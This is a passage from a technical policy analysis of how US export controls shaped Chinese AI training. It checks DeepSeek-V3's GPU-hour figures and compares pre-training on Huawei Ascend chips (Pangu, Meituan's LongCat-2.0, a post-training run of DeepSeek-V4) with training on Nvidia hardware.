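This limit changes the model itself, because a token cannot always reach the eight experts that suit it best. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek tested how the routing affected accuracy but don't report the result, so quality may have dropped slightly. DeepSeek calculated that the scheme could serve up to 13 experts per token with the same communication overhead. V3 uses eight, so NVLink does not seem to have restricted the number of experts.

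The largest gain probably came from overlapping communication with calculation. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds small batches of text into the model from both ends of the chain of chips, so each chip has two pieces of work at once, one going forwards through the model and one going backwards. While data for one is in transit, the chip calculates on the other. DeepSeek says nearly all of the communication overlapped with calculation in this way. The method required a second copy of the parameters, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 small parallel processors to manage the transfers.

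Training in FP8 also sped up the arithmetic and halved the data in each token sent to an expert, though results still came back in 16 bits. The H800's FP8 circuits keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up products, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error with 16-bit numbers. The H100 has the same FP8 circuits, so its users could have gained just as much from FP8.

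### Checking the GPU-hours

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 and post-training 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. The company priced these at $5.6 million, a figure that leaves out earlier research and experiments. The formulas for training compute and run time give a quick check on whether the pre-training hours are plausible:

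6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion operations per second per GPU

That is about 35 per cent of the H800's BF16 peak. It is an ordinary result, a little below the 38 to 43 per cent that Meta reported for Llama 3 on H100s.

Zhao and colleagues give a higher figure, 385 trillion operations per second, or 39 per cent. The two figures differ only because the simple formula gives 222 billion operations per token, while their 250 billion includes the attention calculations that relate tokens to each other. At the speed they report, 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips, almost exactly what DeepSeek claimed.

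This shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other and achievable on the chip, but they all come from DeepSeek. The pre-training total is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 GPU-hours the company reports per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have multiplied a typical rate by the number of training tokens. If so, the total leaves out time lost to faults and restarts.

The comparison with Meta also overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. Meta's percentage is for training in BF16, but DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in FP8, where the chip's peak speed is twice as high. Measured against the FP8 peak, V3's utilization was only 17 to 19 per cent. The right peak for comparison is somewhere between the BF16 and FP8 figures, because some steps stayed in 16 bits or more. DeepSeek evidently lost some of the potential gain from FP8 to communication, format conversions or other overheads.

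The check cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 because both have the same peak rate. In *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, University of Virginia researchers calculated that DeepSeek's methods would deliver the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s. They could not confirm that DeepSeek used those chips, but they had no technical evidence that it evaded the controls. Perhaps the best evidence that DeepSeek used H800s is that its design avoids tensor parallelism, which a developer with H100s would have had less reason to avoid.

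### What H100s would have saved

Nobody seems to have published the same run on both the H800 and the H100, but DeepSeek's figures allow a rough upper limit on how much the H800 added to the cost. A cluster of 2,048 H100s would have had the same arithmetic rate, memory and network between servers. If DualPipe hid the communication, the main remaining loss was the 20 of each GPU's 132 processors that managed it. If faster links had freed all 20 for arithmetic, the run would have taken 112/132 of the time, or 46 days instead of 54. That would have saved about 400,000 GPU-hours, worth $0.8 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed.

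The true saving was probably smaller. An H100 cluster would still have needed some processors to handle traffic between servers. Chips also sat idle for about a tenth of each training step while the chain filled or emptied, and freeing processors would have done little to reduce that. However, this estimate ignores the possibility that faster links might have allowed a simpler and more efficient way of dividing the work.

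It also leaves out the engineers' time. DeepSeek wrote its training software from scratch and used low-level instructions to keep the transfers from disturbing the calculations. A company without engineers who can do this would have lost more to the slow links, possibly a lot more. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes the H800 as matching the H100's performance, which seems about right for DeepSeek's pre-training but too generous in general.

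Nvidia also soon surpassed the H100 with its Blackwell generation, which can link 72 chips through NVLink, so far more of the traffic between experts can avoid the slower network. Zhao and colleagues estimated that, if communication were the only limit, a V3-like model could generate 67 tokens per second over the network DeepSeek used and about 1,200 with 72 linked Blackwell chips, though they call the second figure purely theoretical. An H100 cluster on the same network would also have been limited to near 67, so the difference comes from lacking Blackwell, not from the cut in the H800's NVLink bandwidth. Generation speed matters for training mainly in reinforcement learning.

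### The cost of having fewer chips

After October 2023, Chinese companies could no longer buy H800s without a licence. Lenovo's product library, Lenovo Press, marked the chip as withdrawn on 31 October. It takes almost seven H20s, the legal replacement, to match the peak rate of one H800.

Zhao and colleagues designed a network for V3 that could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, about as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. They write that DeepSeek deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". With eight times as many chips, the company could have finished V3 in about a week, or trained a larger model with eight times as much compute over the same 54 days.

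That comparison probably overstates the loss. The 16,384 figure is the most this switch arrangement can support, and the paper doesn't say that DeepSeek had the money or the plans to fill it. DeepSeek also had access to chips outside this cluster, because High-Flyer, the trading firm that owns it, had acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before the 2022 rules. But even if DeepSeek would have bought only twice as many H800s, the shortage reduced its computing power far more than the slow links did.

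The size of the cluster also limits which models are practical. At the same utilization, training a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken the 2,048 H800s about 530 days. By using a mixture of experts, DeepSeek could train a very large model in under two months. Liang has called "the embargo on high-end chips" the company's main constraint, according to RAND.

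### R1, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5

DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, by further training V3's base model, so most of the computation behind R1 is V3's pre-training. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says in *The H20 Problem* that the vast majority of the chips behind V3 and R1 were H800s and H20s, but DeepSeek's report on V3 mentions only H800s. DeepSeek might have used H20s for R1's reinforcement learning, since they are good at generating text, but that is a guess. When Washington raised claims in 2025 that DeepSeek had got round the controls, Nvidia replied that its internal checks showed the company had obtained only H800s, according to Notebookcheck. Nvidia had an obvious interest in that answer, and it is hard to reconcile with IFP's mention of H20s, which were legal at the time.

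Moonshot AI used the H800 for longer. Its July 2025 technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters, pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than V3. In November 2025, answering questions about a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's co-founder Yang Zhilin and his team said they had used H800s and had fewer GPUs than the industry's giants, according to Deep News' *Yang Zhilin Responds* (2025). Yang said the widely quoted training cost of $4.6 million was not an official figure.

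Moonshot dealt with the slow links by spreading each full set of experts over 16 chips, where DeepSeek used 64, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), notes on the model's technical report. Sixteen chips fill two servers, so no token has to be sent to more than two. Each chip must store more experts, but the model needs no rule to limit how many servers a token reaches. A second company could thus train a strong model on H800s without copying DeepSeek's whole approach.

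Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 and again reported using H800 clusters, in a line from its technical report quoted in Glenn Lockwood's notes, *Kimi K2.5*. The servers in these clusters communicate over a form of Ethernet, but in November 2025 the team had described InfiniBand, a faster-responding and more expensive kind of network. Moonshot may therefore have had more than one H800 cluster, owned or rented. The company hasn't said how many GPUs it used for either model, so the check on V3's hours cannot be repeated for them.

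According to NVIDIA's developer page *Kimi-K2.5*, Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2's base model on about 15 trillion more tokens. Together with K2's original pre-training, this took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.8 times as much as V3's pre-training a little over a year earlier. McGuire says the largest training runs grew 4.2-fold a year, which would mean more than fourfold growth over the same period. Slower growth is what a chip shortage should produce, but this comparison is only weak evidence that the controls were the cause, because it involves two companies with different budgets and leaves out reinforcement learning.

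### Did V3 show that the controls don't work?

Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS. Two days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress by forcing its engineers to be efficient.

The usual reply is that DeepSeek's chips were legal. Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher, told the House science committee that officials had realized by December 2022 that sales of the H800 and the similar A800 would undermine the policy, but didn't stop them until October 2023. RAND says officials realized this a month earlier. Allen said Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China during the year in between, though nobody has published how much of that came from H800s. IFP notes that the H800 was on the market for only about seven months.

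DeepSeek's V3 did not test the 2023 export rules, because it was trained on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until those rules took effect. The 2022 rules had led Nvidia to slow the links between chips in the H800, and V3 is good evidence that slow links do little to stop a capable developer.

RAND goes further and argues that V3 would have been harder to train if the Commerce Department had acted faster. That is probably true, but the difference may have been modest. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s could in theory have done V3's pre-training in about two months at only 20 per cent utilization, though DeepSeek would have had to take all of them away from other work and manage without FP8, which the A100 lacks.

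Export controls seem to explain only part of DeepSeek's efficiency. DeepSeek clearly avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800, and the four-server limit suited the balance between the chip's links and the network. These methods help less on chips with faster links. The mixture-of-experts design saved far more, and any company that wanted to spend less would have had reason to use it. Zhao and colleagues present their work partly as a way for small teams to compete with companies that can afford huge clusters. American developers can use the same methods on more chips, so DeepSeek's efficiency does not make up for its shortage of chips.

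In *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang argue that it was premature to call the controls ineffective when DeepSeek became famous, because they count October 2023 as the start of real restrictions on AI chips. Companies can keep using their existing chips for years after a sales ban, so the ban starts to hurt only when developers want to train models that need more compute than those chips can provide.

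In early 2025 it was reasonable to argue that it was too early to judge the 2023 rules, but it no longer is. If McGuire's growth rate is right, a stock of chips large enough for one of the largest training runs in October 2023 would have provided about a quarter of what such a run needed a year later, and less than one seventieth by October 2026. Old stock stays useful longer for models somewhat below the largest, and H800s were still good enough for Kimi K2.5 more than two years after the ban. Any judgment of the rules now also has to account for what Chinese developers added to their H800s. DeepSeek, for example, had turned partly to Huawei's chips by the time of V4.

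## Whether Ascend chips can carry frontier pre-training

Chinese companies have probably done at least two pre-training runs on domestic accelerators that were each about three times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Huawei reported one on its own Ascend chips in April 2025. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan reported another, on more than 50,000 accelerators that were most likely Ascends. Nobody outside the two companies has verified either run, and both were probably far smaller than the largest American ones. The published figures also suggest that a developer needs several Ascends to match one H800 in pre-training.

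### Why pre-training is harder than serving users

Pre-training depends more than inference does on computing speed, where Ascend chips are weakest. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) states that computation tends to limit training, while memory access tends to limit inference. On paper, the Ascend 910C almost matches the H100's memory bandwidth, but its peak computing rate is only 38 per cent of the H100's when the H100 trains in FP8, a number format the 910C does not support.

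Developers can partly work around the 910C's lack of FP8 when serving users. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has run its models on the 910C by converting them to INT8, which stores whole numbers in eight bits. A finished model's parameters stay fixed, so engineers can choose a suitable scale for them in advance. In training, the corrections to the parameters vary widely in size and keep changing, so they are much harder to fit into evenly spaced whole numbers. A developer pre-training on the 910C would therefore normally use BF16 and forgo FP8's savings in time, memory and link traffic.

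Pre-training also requires every chip to finish its part of a step before the next step can begin, so one slow chip can hold up thousands. When a company serves users, it runs many separate copies of a model, and the others carry on if one is slow.

Hardware failures become more frequent as a training job uses more chips. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a 16-chip server would have a failure about every four months, but a 50,000-chip training job would have one about every 53 minutes. After each failure, engineers have to replace or bypass the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy of the model, losing the work done since. The five-year figure is invented, but any realistic figure leads to the same problem.

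Finally, Ascend chips rely on CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. It supplies the small programs (kernels) that carry out each operation on the chip and the code that moves data between chips. When a developer invents a new kind of layer, somebody has to write fast kernels for it. Nvidia users often do this first, because most researchers work on Nvidia chips.

In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes setting up two versions of a DeepSeek-V4 model on a single machine with 16 Ascend devices. He needed twelve patches to Huawei's version of a popular serving program and had to turn off several speed optimizations that gave wrong results or crashed. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes stopped with low-level errors that crashed the program.

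One of the faults Yu found would be especially dangerous in training. When he split the model's layers between two groups of chips, the software mishandled the data passing between them and corrupted the output without reporting an error. A similar fault in a pre-training run could waste weeks of work before anyone noticed.

His study covers only serving, though, and many of his patches were for code that a training run would not use. Both models also had features that were new to Ascend. The study is good evidence that CANN was still immature in mid-2026, at least for new kinds of model, but it doesn't show that a team with Huawei's help and a model designed for the chip would have the same trouble.

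### What Huawei has trained on its own chips

Huawei had such a team. In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), it describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters, which it pre-trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The usual formula gives the compute:

6 × 135 billion parameters × 13.2 trillion tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Huawei's training run used about three times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. If Huawei used 910Bs, which have a peak rate of about 320 trillion operations per second, the run would have taken roughly three months at 50 per cent utilization or five months at 30 per cent. Huawei reports that, in its own evaluations, the model beat Meta's Llama 405B and was competitive with DeepSeek-R1.

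A dense model is easier to train, since no tokens have to travel between experts. The following month Huawei reported on a mixture-of-experts model, *Pangu Ultra MoE*, with 718 billion parameters. To fit the model to the chip, Huawei's engineers wrote a simulator of the Ascend 910B and compared around 10,000 possible designs, looking for one that would keep the chips busy in both training and inference.

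The engineers designed the model to suit the hardware. They say their Ascend has a lot of computing power relative to its memory and link bandwidth, so they made the layers wide, which gives the chip more arithmetic to do for each piece of data it fetches. They also made the dimensions of the model's main calculations multiples of 256, because the chip multiplies numbers in 16-by-16 blocks.

The engineers then cut traffic between servers by sending each token across as few times as possible and doing most of the sorting by expert inside each server, where links are faster. They overlapped the remaining transfers with calculation, as DeepSeek had done. To free memory on the chips, they moved some intermediate results to the host computer's memory until the chips needed them again. The chips had spent 19 per cent of their time idle while the chain filled and emptied, and dividing the layers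 more evenly cut this to 10.5 per cent.

Huawei reports 30.0 per cent utilization on about 6,000 chips, up from 18.9 per cent on 4,000 before these changes. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. These two figures can be checked against V3 because the models are similar in size. The dimensions Huawei gives imply about 39 billion active parameters, compared with V3's 37 billion.

6 × 39 billion × 1.46 million tokens per second ÷ 6,000 chips ≈ 57 trillion operations per second per chip

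The formula's result is only about 18 per cent of a 910B's peak. Huawei's count of operations works out to 96 trillion per chip per second, or 30 per cent of peak. Most of the difference probably comes from the attention calculations, which the formula leaves out.

DeepSeek's H800s each ran at 343 trillion operations per second by the simple formula, or 385 trillion by DeepSeek's own fuller count. On these figures, one H800 had the throughput of four to six Ascends. At the speed Huawei reports, 6,000 Ascends would take 117 days to process V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s took 54 days. Part of the gap arises because DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), which the 910B does not support, and part because Huawei seems to have trained on longer texts.

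The 117-day estimate also assumes that the cluster runs without interruption, because utilization figures usually exclude time spent on repairs and restarts. *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports 17.2 seconds per training step, and processing 14.8 trillion tokens would take nearly 600,000 such steps.

Huawei sells the chips, so it had a reason to publish a good result. It also had better access to the people who design the chips and write CANN than any customer could. Its papers are therefore best read as showing what Ascend could do in early 2025 under favourable conditions.

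### DeepSeek's reported failure

The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R2, the successor to its R1 model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips after R1 came out that January. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to its offices. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources said the problems were the main reason R2 missed a planned launch in May.

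The report relies on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. It does not specify which stage of training failed. DeepSeek had made R1 by post-training V3, so "training R2" might have meant a new pre-training run or reinforcement learning on an existing base model.

Even so, the account of DeepSeek's failed training run on Ascend chips is hard to dismiss. DeepSeek has some of the best low-level engineers in China, as its work on the H800 showed, and if they could not make Ascend work with Huawei's help, most companies would have struggled too. The account is also the only prominent one of a failed run. Companies announce the models they finish and say little about the ones they abandon, so published reports are bound to make domestic chips look more reliable than they are.

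DeepSeek's failure is compatible with Huawei's success a few months earlier. Huawei chose a model to suit the chip, while DeepSeek had spent years writing software for Nvidia's hardware, including low-level instructions that run only on Nvidia chips and methods that depend on FP8. Moving this software to Ascend in a few months would have been hard even if the chips had been reliable. If that was the problem, it should shrink as DeepSeek rewrites its software. By the time of V4, DeepSeek had apparently done some of its training on Ascend chips.

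### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan's run matters more for judging the controls, because Meituan used far more chips and doesn't sell them. According to its model card, *LongCat-2.0* is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active. Meituan pre-trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens and says training and large-scale deployment ran entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod is a group of servers with fast links between them.

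Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, compared the press coverage with Meituan's launch post and found that the post never uses the words "domestic" or "Chinese". The post says the company used "over 50K AI ASICs" but names no chipmaker. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* still attributes the phrase about domestic accelerators to Meituan. So does Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of the company's technical blog that Tabbit marks as unverified. Meituan may have been more explicit in Chinese.

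The clues suggest that Meituan used Huawei's Ascend chips, but it is less clear which model. Tabbit says Meituan acknowledged HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. According to the launch post, each accelerator had significantly less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham take this to rule out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and suggest the 910B, which has 64. But a 910C consists of two processors with 64 gigabytes each, and xyzlabs reports in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that people who identify the chip as a 910C rely partly on that figure. Meituan might have counted each processor as an accelerator.

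The size of the superpods is weak evidence that Meituan used the 910C. Meituan says each superpod had up to 48 machines. At the usual eight chips per machine, that makes 384 chips, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses the 910C. If Meituan did use the 910C, "over 50K" accelerators might mean about 25,000 complete chips, with the two dies in each counted separately.

#### Checking Meituan's figures

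The simple formula puts LongCat-2.0's pre-training compute at 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is no more than Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra a year earlier. Meituan's achievement was to train a more complicated kind of model on a much larger cluster, and to do so as a customer rather than as the chips' maker.

Meituan's figure for pre-training time has changed. A version of the model card says that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-hours", but Nugraha quotes it as saying "millions of accelerator-days", which is 24 times as long. The figure in hours cannot be right if the chips were 910Bs, because even nine million accelerator-hours would have required each chip to perform 311 trillion useful operations per second, almost its entire peak rate.

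Days are much more plausible. Tabbit says the run took more than a month. If 50,000 accelerators ran for 40 days, the total would be two million accelerator-days, and each accelerator would have averaged about 58 trillion operations per second, including any time lost to faults. That is close to the 57 trillion derived above for *Pangu Ultra MoE*. The agreement is partly luck, because "more than a month" is vague. A 35-day run would give 67 trillion, and a 60-day run would give 39 trillion. Still, Meituan's claims are consistent with each other and with what Huawei had reported for similar hardware.

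Tech Buzz China and Cunningham reach a similar estimate of 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days. They use Huawei's 30 per cent utilization and assume that the cluster made progress 40 to 75 per cent of the time. Their estimate is probably a little optimistic, because they combine Huawei's percentage with the simple formula, which gives only about 18 per cent utilization for Huawei's cluster. If Meituan's chips worked at that lower rate, the run would have taken about 41 days even without interruptions.

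At the rate DeepSeek achieved, about 8,500 H800s would have finished training LongCat-2.0 in the same 40 days. On this estimate, each H800 was worth about six of Meituan's accelerators, or three 910Cs if Meituan counted each 910C's two processors separately. Domestic chips made the run possible, but Meituan had to find, connect, power and maintain several times as many of them as it would have needed H800s.

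#### How Meituan kept the cluster running

Memory was the main bottleneck. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model needs 25.6 terabytes, the full memory of 400 chips with 64 gigabytes each. Meituan divided the work between chips in six ways, one of which was specific to a 135-billion-parameter table of common word sequences. The table adds knowledge to the model without adding much arithmetic. According to Tabbit's summary, the company also recalculated some intermediate results and moved others off the chip when memory ran out.

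Meituan says linking the servers into superpods raised training speed by about 30 per cent. It says that, to guard against errors, its software performed calculations in a fixed order, so repeating a step gave exactly the same answer and engineers could tell a hardware fault from ordinary variation. It also checked for flipped bits in memory and steered traffic away from faulty links, which went back into service only after a stress test.

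The company reports "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes", meaning it never had to return to a much earlier copy of the model because training had gone wrong. If true, this is quite impressive for a cluster of that size. But a run can avoid rollbacks and still stop often, since restarting from a recent copy after a chip fails is not usually called a rollback. Tabbit mentions a cut of more than 70 per cent in the failure rate, which is hard to interpret without the original rate.

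The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a 30-day run in which Meituan trained an earlier model on 20 trillion tokens, with the system available for training 98.48 per cent of the time. Meituan did not say which accelerators it used for that model either, so the figure does not establish how reliable Ascend clusters are. The report shows that Meituan measures availability, so the lack of a figure for LongCat-2.0 is more noticeable.

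#### How good the model is

LongCat-2.0 is a strong model, but it was not at the frontier in training compute or performance. Its pre-training used about a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model. In Meituan's own benchmark table, it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 58.6 for GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. In the full table, which Nugraha reproduces, it trailed Opus 4.8 on seven of ten benchmarks and led on three. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say that outside tests put it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

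The benchmark scores do not show that the chips are to blame for this, because they cannot separate the chips' effects from ordinary differences in skill between companies. Accelerators that calculate correctly produce much the same model whoever made them, and its quality depends on the design, the data, the post-training and the amount of compute. Domestic chips might have made more compute too expensive, or pushed Meituan towards a design that fits limited memory but is less useful to users.

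Meituan has not published what the cluster cost, how much power it used, how many engineers worked on the project or how many trial runs came before the successful one. Needing a year to prepare for a 40-day run would have slowed a company considerably, even if the run itself went well.

Other Chinese organizations, including the speech-technology company iFlytek and the state-owned carrier China Telecom, have announced language models trained on Ascend. LongCat-2.0 is the most informative case because of its size and because Meituan published enough numbers to check.

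### Post-training DeepSeek-V4 on the 910C

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute reached 34.22 per cent utilization when they further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs in a CloudMatrix system. This seems to be the highest utilization reported for a very large mixture-of-experts model on Ascend.

The team started from DeepSeek's finished model and specialized it in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. They used continued pre-training, which means training a model that already works on more text about a subject, and then fine-tuned it on only about 10,000 examples. The work therefore did not test whether an Ascend cluster can pre-train a model from random parameters on trillions of tokens.

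It is evidence about speed because the chips perform the same kind of forward and backward passes as in pre-training. At 34.22 per cent of the 910C's peak, each chip performed about 257 trillion operations per second, two thirds of the 385 trillion that DeepSeek reports for the H800. That is far better than the comparison with *Pangu Ultra MoE* suggests, even allowing for the 910C's higher peak. A careful team can apparently run Ascend chips at good speed, at least while nothing fails.

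With openly available software, the same system reached only 11.67 per cent. *SLAI T-Rex* found that communication took up 52 per cent of the chips' working time in the basic setup. Traffic between experts, which had been a major problem for DeepSeek on the H800, was only 7.6 per cent because Huawei's system has fast links. Most of the remaining communication came from combining partial results and passing data between the chips that held successive layers.

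DeepSeek-V4's new attention method was the other large problem. It reduces arithmetic by using only some of the earlier text, but finding and collecting the right pieces requires a lot of irregular memory access. On Ascend, these operations took about a quarter of the calculation time, while the circuits meant for them were busy less than a tenth of the time. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept its circuits busy over 90 per cent of the time. The team rewrote many of the slow kernels, partly with an AI agent it built for the purpose.

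The nearly threefold gain came on the same chips, so much of Ascend's weakness was in the software. This supports Liang Wenfeng's apparent view that domestic chips will soon lose their reputation for poor tools. But any developer who adopts a new design may have to redo the software work, and a company without engineers who can do it could be stuck near 12 per cent.

### How many Ascends equal one Nvidia chip

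In the leaked transcript of his talk to investors, Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio by comparing the Ascend 950DT with the GB300, an improved Blackwell. They concluded that the ratio was fair for serving users but much too generous to Huawei for pre-training.

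The table puts their results beside the ratios that follow from the training reports.

| Nvidia chip | Ascend chip | What is compared | Ascends per Nvidia chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 950DT | Memory size and bandwidth | about 2 | Specifications |
| GB300 | 950DT | Peak rate in the same number format | about 5 | Specifications |
| GB300 | 950DT | Serving users | about 3 | Model by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham |
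| GB300 | 910C or 950DT | Pre-training, including lost time | 8 to 10 | Model by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham |
| H800 | 910B | Pre-training, while running normally | 4 to 6 | DeepSeek's and Huawei's own figures |
| H800 | 910C | Training steps, while running normally | about 1.5 | DeepSeek's figure and *SLAI T-Rex* |

The inference estimate is plausible because serving depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the GB300 has only about twice the 950DT's. The estimate of eight to ten for pre-training needs more support. The GB300's peak rate is about five times the 950DT's, so the estimate holds only if the GB300 also uses 1.6 to two times as large a share of its peak rate in training.

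Utilization accounts for some of this. Meta's utilization figure for Llama 3 on H100s is about 1.3 to 1.4 times Huawei's 30 per cent. That difference alone would make a GB300 worth six or seven 950DTs. The rest has to come from Ascend clusters losing more time to faults and restarts. If an Nvidia cluster made progress 95 per cent of the time and an Ascend cluster 70 per cent, a GB300 would be worth about nine 950DTs.

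Those two percentages are only illustrations, and nobody seems to have published comparable figures for both kinds of cluster. A reasonable guess is therefore that a customer whose Ascend cluster breaks down often needs eight to ten Ascend chips to equal one GB300. A team that matches the Shenzhen engineers' utilization and keeps its chips running more likely needs about six. Liang's 16,000 chips would then be worth between about 1,600 and 2,700 GB300s for pre-training, rather than 4,000.

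Liang may not have meant the ratio to cover pre-training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think a fleet of this size could handle DeepSeek's current users and much of its post-training, since reinforcement learning mostly consists of generating text. They also say DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. If so, that is strong evidence that Ascend chips are weak at pre-training, because these companies know both kinds of chip well and have strong political reasons to prefer Huawei's.

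### Whether the 950 series changes this

All the results above come from older Ascend chips, and no developer seems to have published utilization figures for a large pre-training run on the 950 series. Going by its specifications, the 950's FP8 support and faster links should fix several of the older chips' weaknesses. But a new number format needs new kernels, and developers have to learn where rounding errors build up. DeepSeek had to work around a precision problem in the H800's FP8 circuits, even though Nvidia's software was much more mature than Ascend's.

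Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate what it would take to train a model like Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model with 104 billion active parameters, on 950DTs. Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used, so they assume 35 trillion, the same as LongCat, which gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They think 50,000 950DTs could finish the run in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days.

The central estimate looks achievable. It requires each chip to average about 113 trillion operations per second. That is roughly twice what Meituan's accelerators seem to have managed, but the chip's peak rate is about three times the 910B's if it trains in FP8. The range is wide because nobody knows how often such a cluster would stop. A model that took 146 days to train might be out of date on release.

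Pre-training also needs a lot of computing before the final run begins. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest that the final run may be a fifth or less of all the computing a developer uses for a new model. If all of that computing ran on the same 50,000 chips, a project with a 49-day final run would take at least eight months. They estimate that with 50,000 GB300s, the same developer could do the final run in about five days and use the time saved to try many more ideas.

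## How Ascend chips and Nvidia GPUs are combined

Chinese developers who have both Ascend chips and Nvidia GPUs can combine them in two ways. In stage splitting, they give each kind of chip separate jobs, such as pre-training on the GPUs and serving users on the Ascends. In a mixed run, they spread one training job over both kinds at once. Stage splitting is much easier and can free a lot of GPU time, but it doesn't let a developer finish a larger final run in the same number of weeks. A mixed run could, but the clearest published tests combining Nvidia and Ascend chips used at most 64 chips in total. DeepSeek probably built V4 by stage splitting, though there are conflicting accounts of the hardware it used.

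### Giving each kind of chip its own jobs

Stage splitting works because building a model involves many jobs that exchange little data. The Ascend cluster runs Huawei's software, the GPU cluster runs Nvidia's, and only text and copies of the model have to pass between them.

The easiest jobs to move to Ascend chips are those in which a model only generates text. They include serving users, evaluating new versions, producing synthetic data to train other models, and generating reinforcement learning rollouts, which are answers that the developer's software scores. These jobs use only the forward pass, so the chips don't have to store gradients or the averages that guide updates. A 1.6-trillion-parameter model that needs 25.6 terabytes of memory in training needs only 1.6 terabytes to generate text, at one byte per parameter. Faults also do less damage than in pre-training, and memory bandwidth,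 where Ascends are relatively strong, matters more than arithmetic speed.

Synthetic data generation is perhaps the best fit, because no user is waiting for the output and the model producing it doesn't change. Evaluation fits nearly as well, but converting a model to another number format for the Ascends may change its scores slightly, so developers should test all the versions they compare on the same kind of chip.

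Rollouts are harder because the model keeps changing. After each update, the training chips have to send new parameters to the chips that generate the answers. This is manageable because a 1.6-trillion-parameter model in four-bit numbers takes up about 800 gigabytes, which a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in just over a minute.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on V4, explains that restarting interrupted answers from scratch trains the model to write shorter answers, because long answers are more likely to be interrupted. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model generates it and resumes from there after a fault. The report describes this system as running on a "GPU cluster", but a developer using Ascend chips that crash often would need something similar.

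Rollouts also cause problems if the two kinds of chip calculate differently. Reinforcement learning software compares the probability the model gave each token when it wrote an answer with the probability it gives that token now. If an Ascend and a GPU get slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, the software wrongly treats the difference as a change in the model. DeepSeek designed its software to give bit-for-bit identical results in pre-training, post-training and inference. Using two makes of chip would probably break that match, because they round and add numbers differently. Developers can approximately correct for the mismatch by giving some answers less weight.

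#### How much GPU time stage splitting frees

Suppose a project needs 100 units of GPU work, and the final pre-training run accounts for 20 of them. If the developer moves 50 of the other 80 units to Ascend chips, the GPUs have 50 units left, so a GPU cluster that would have taken ten months to do all the work finishes its part in five.

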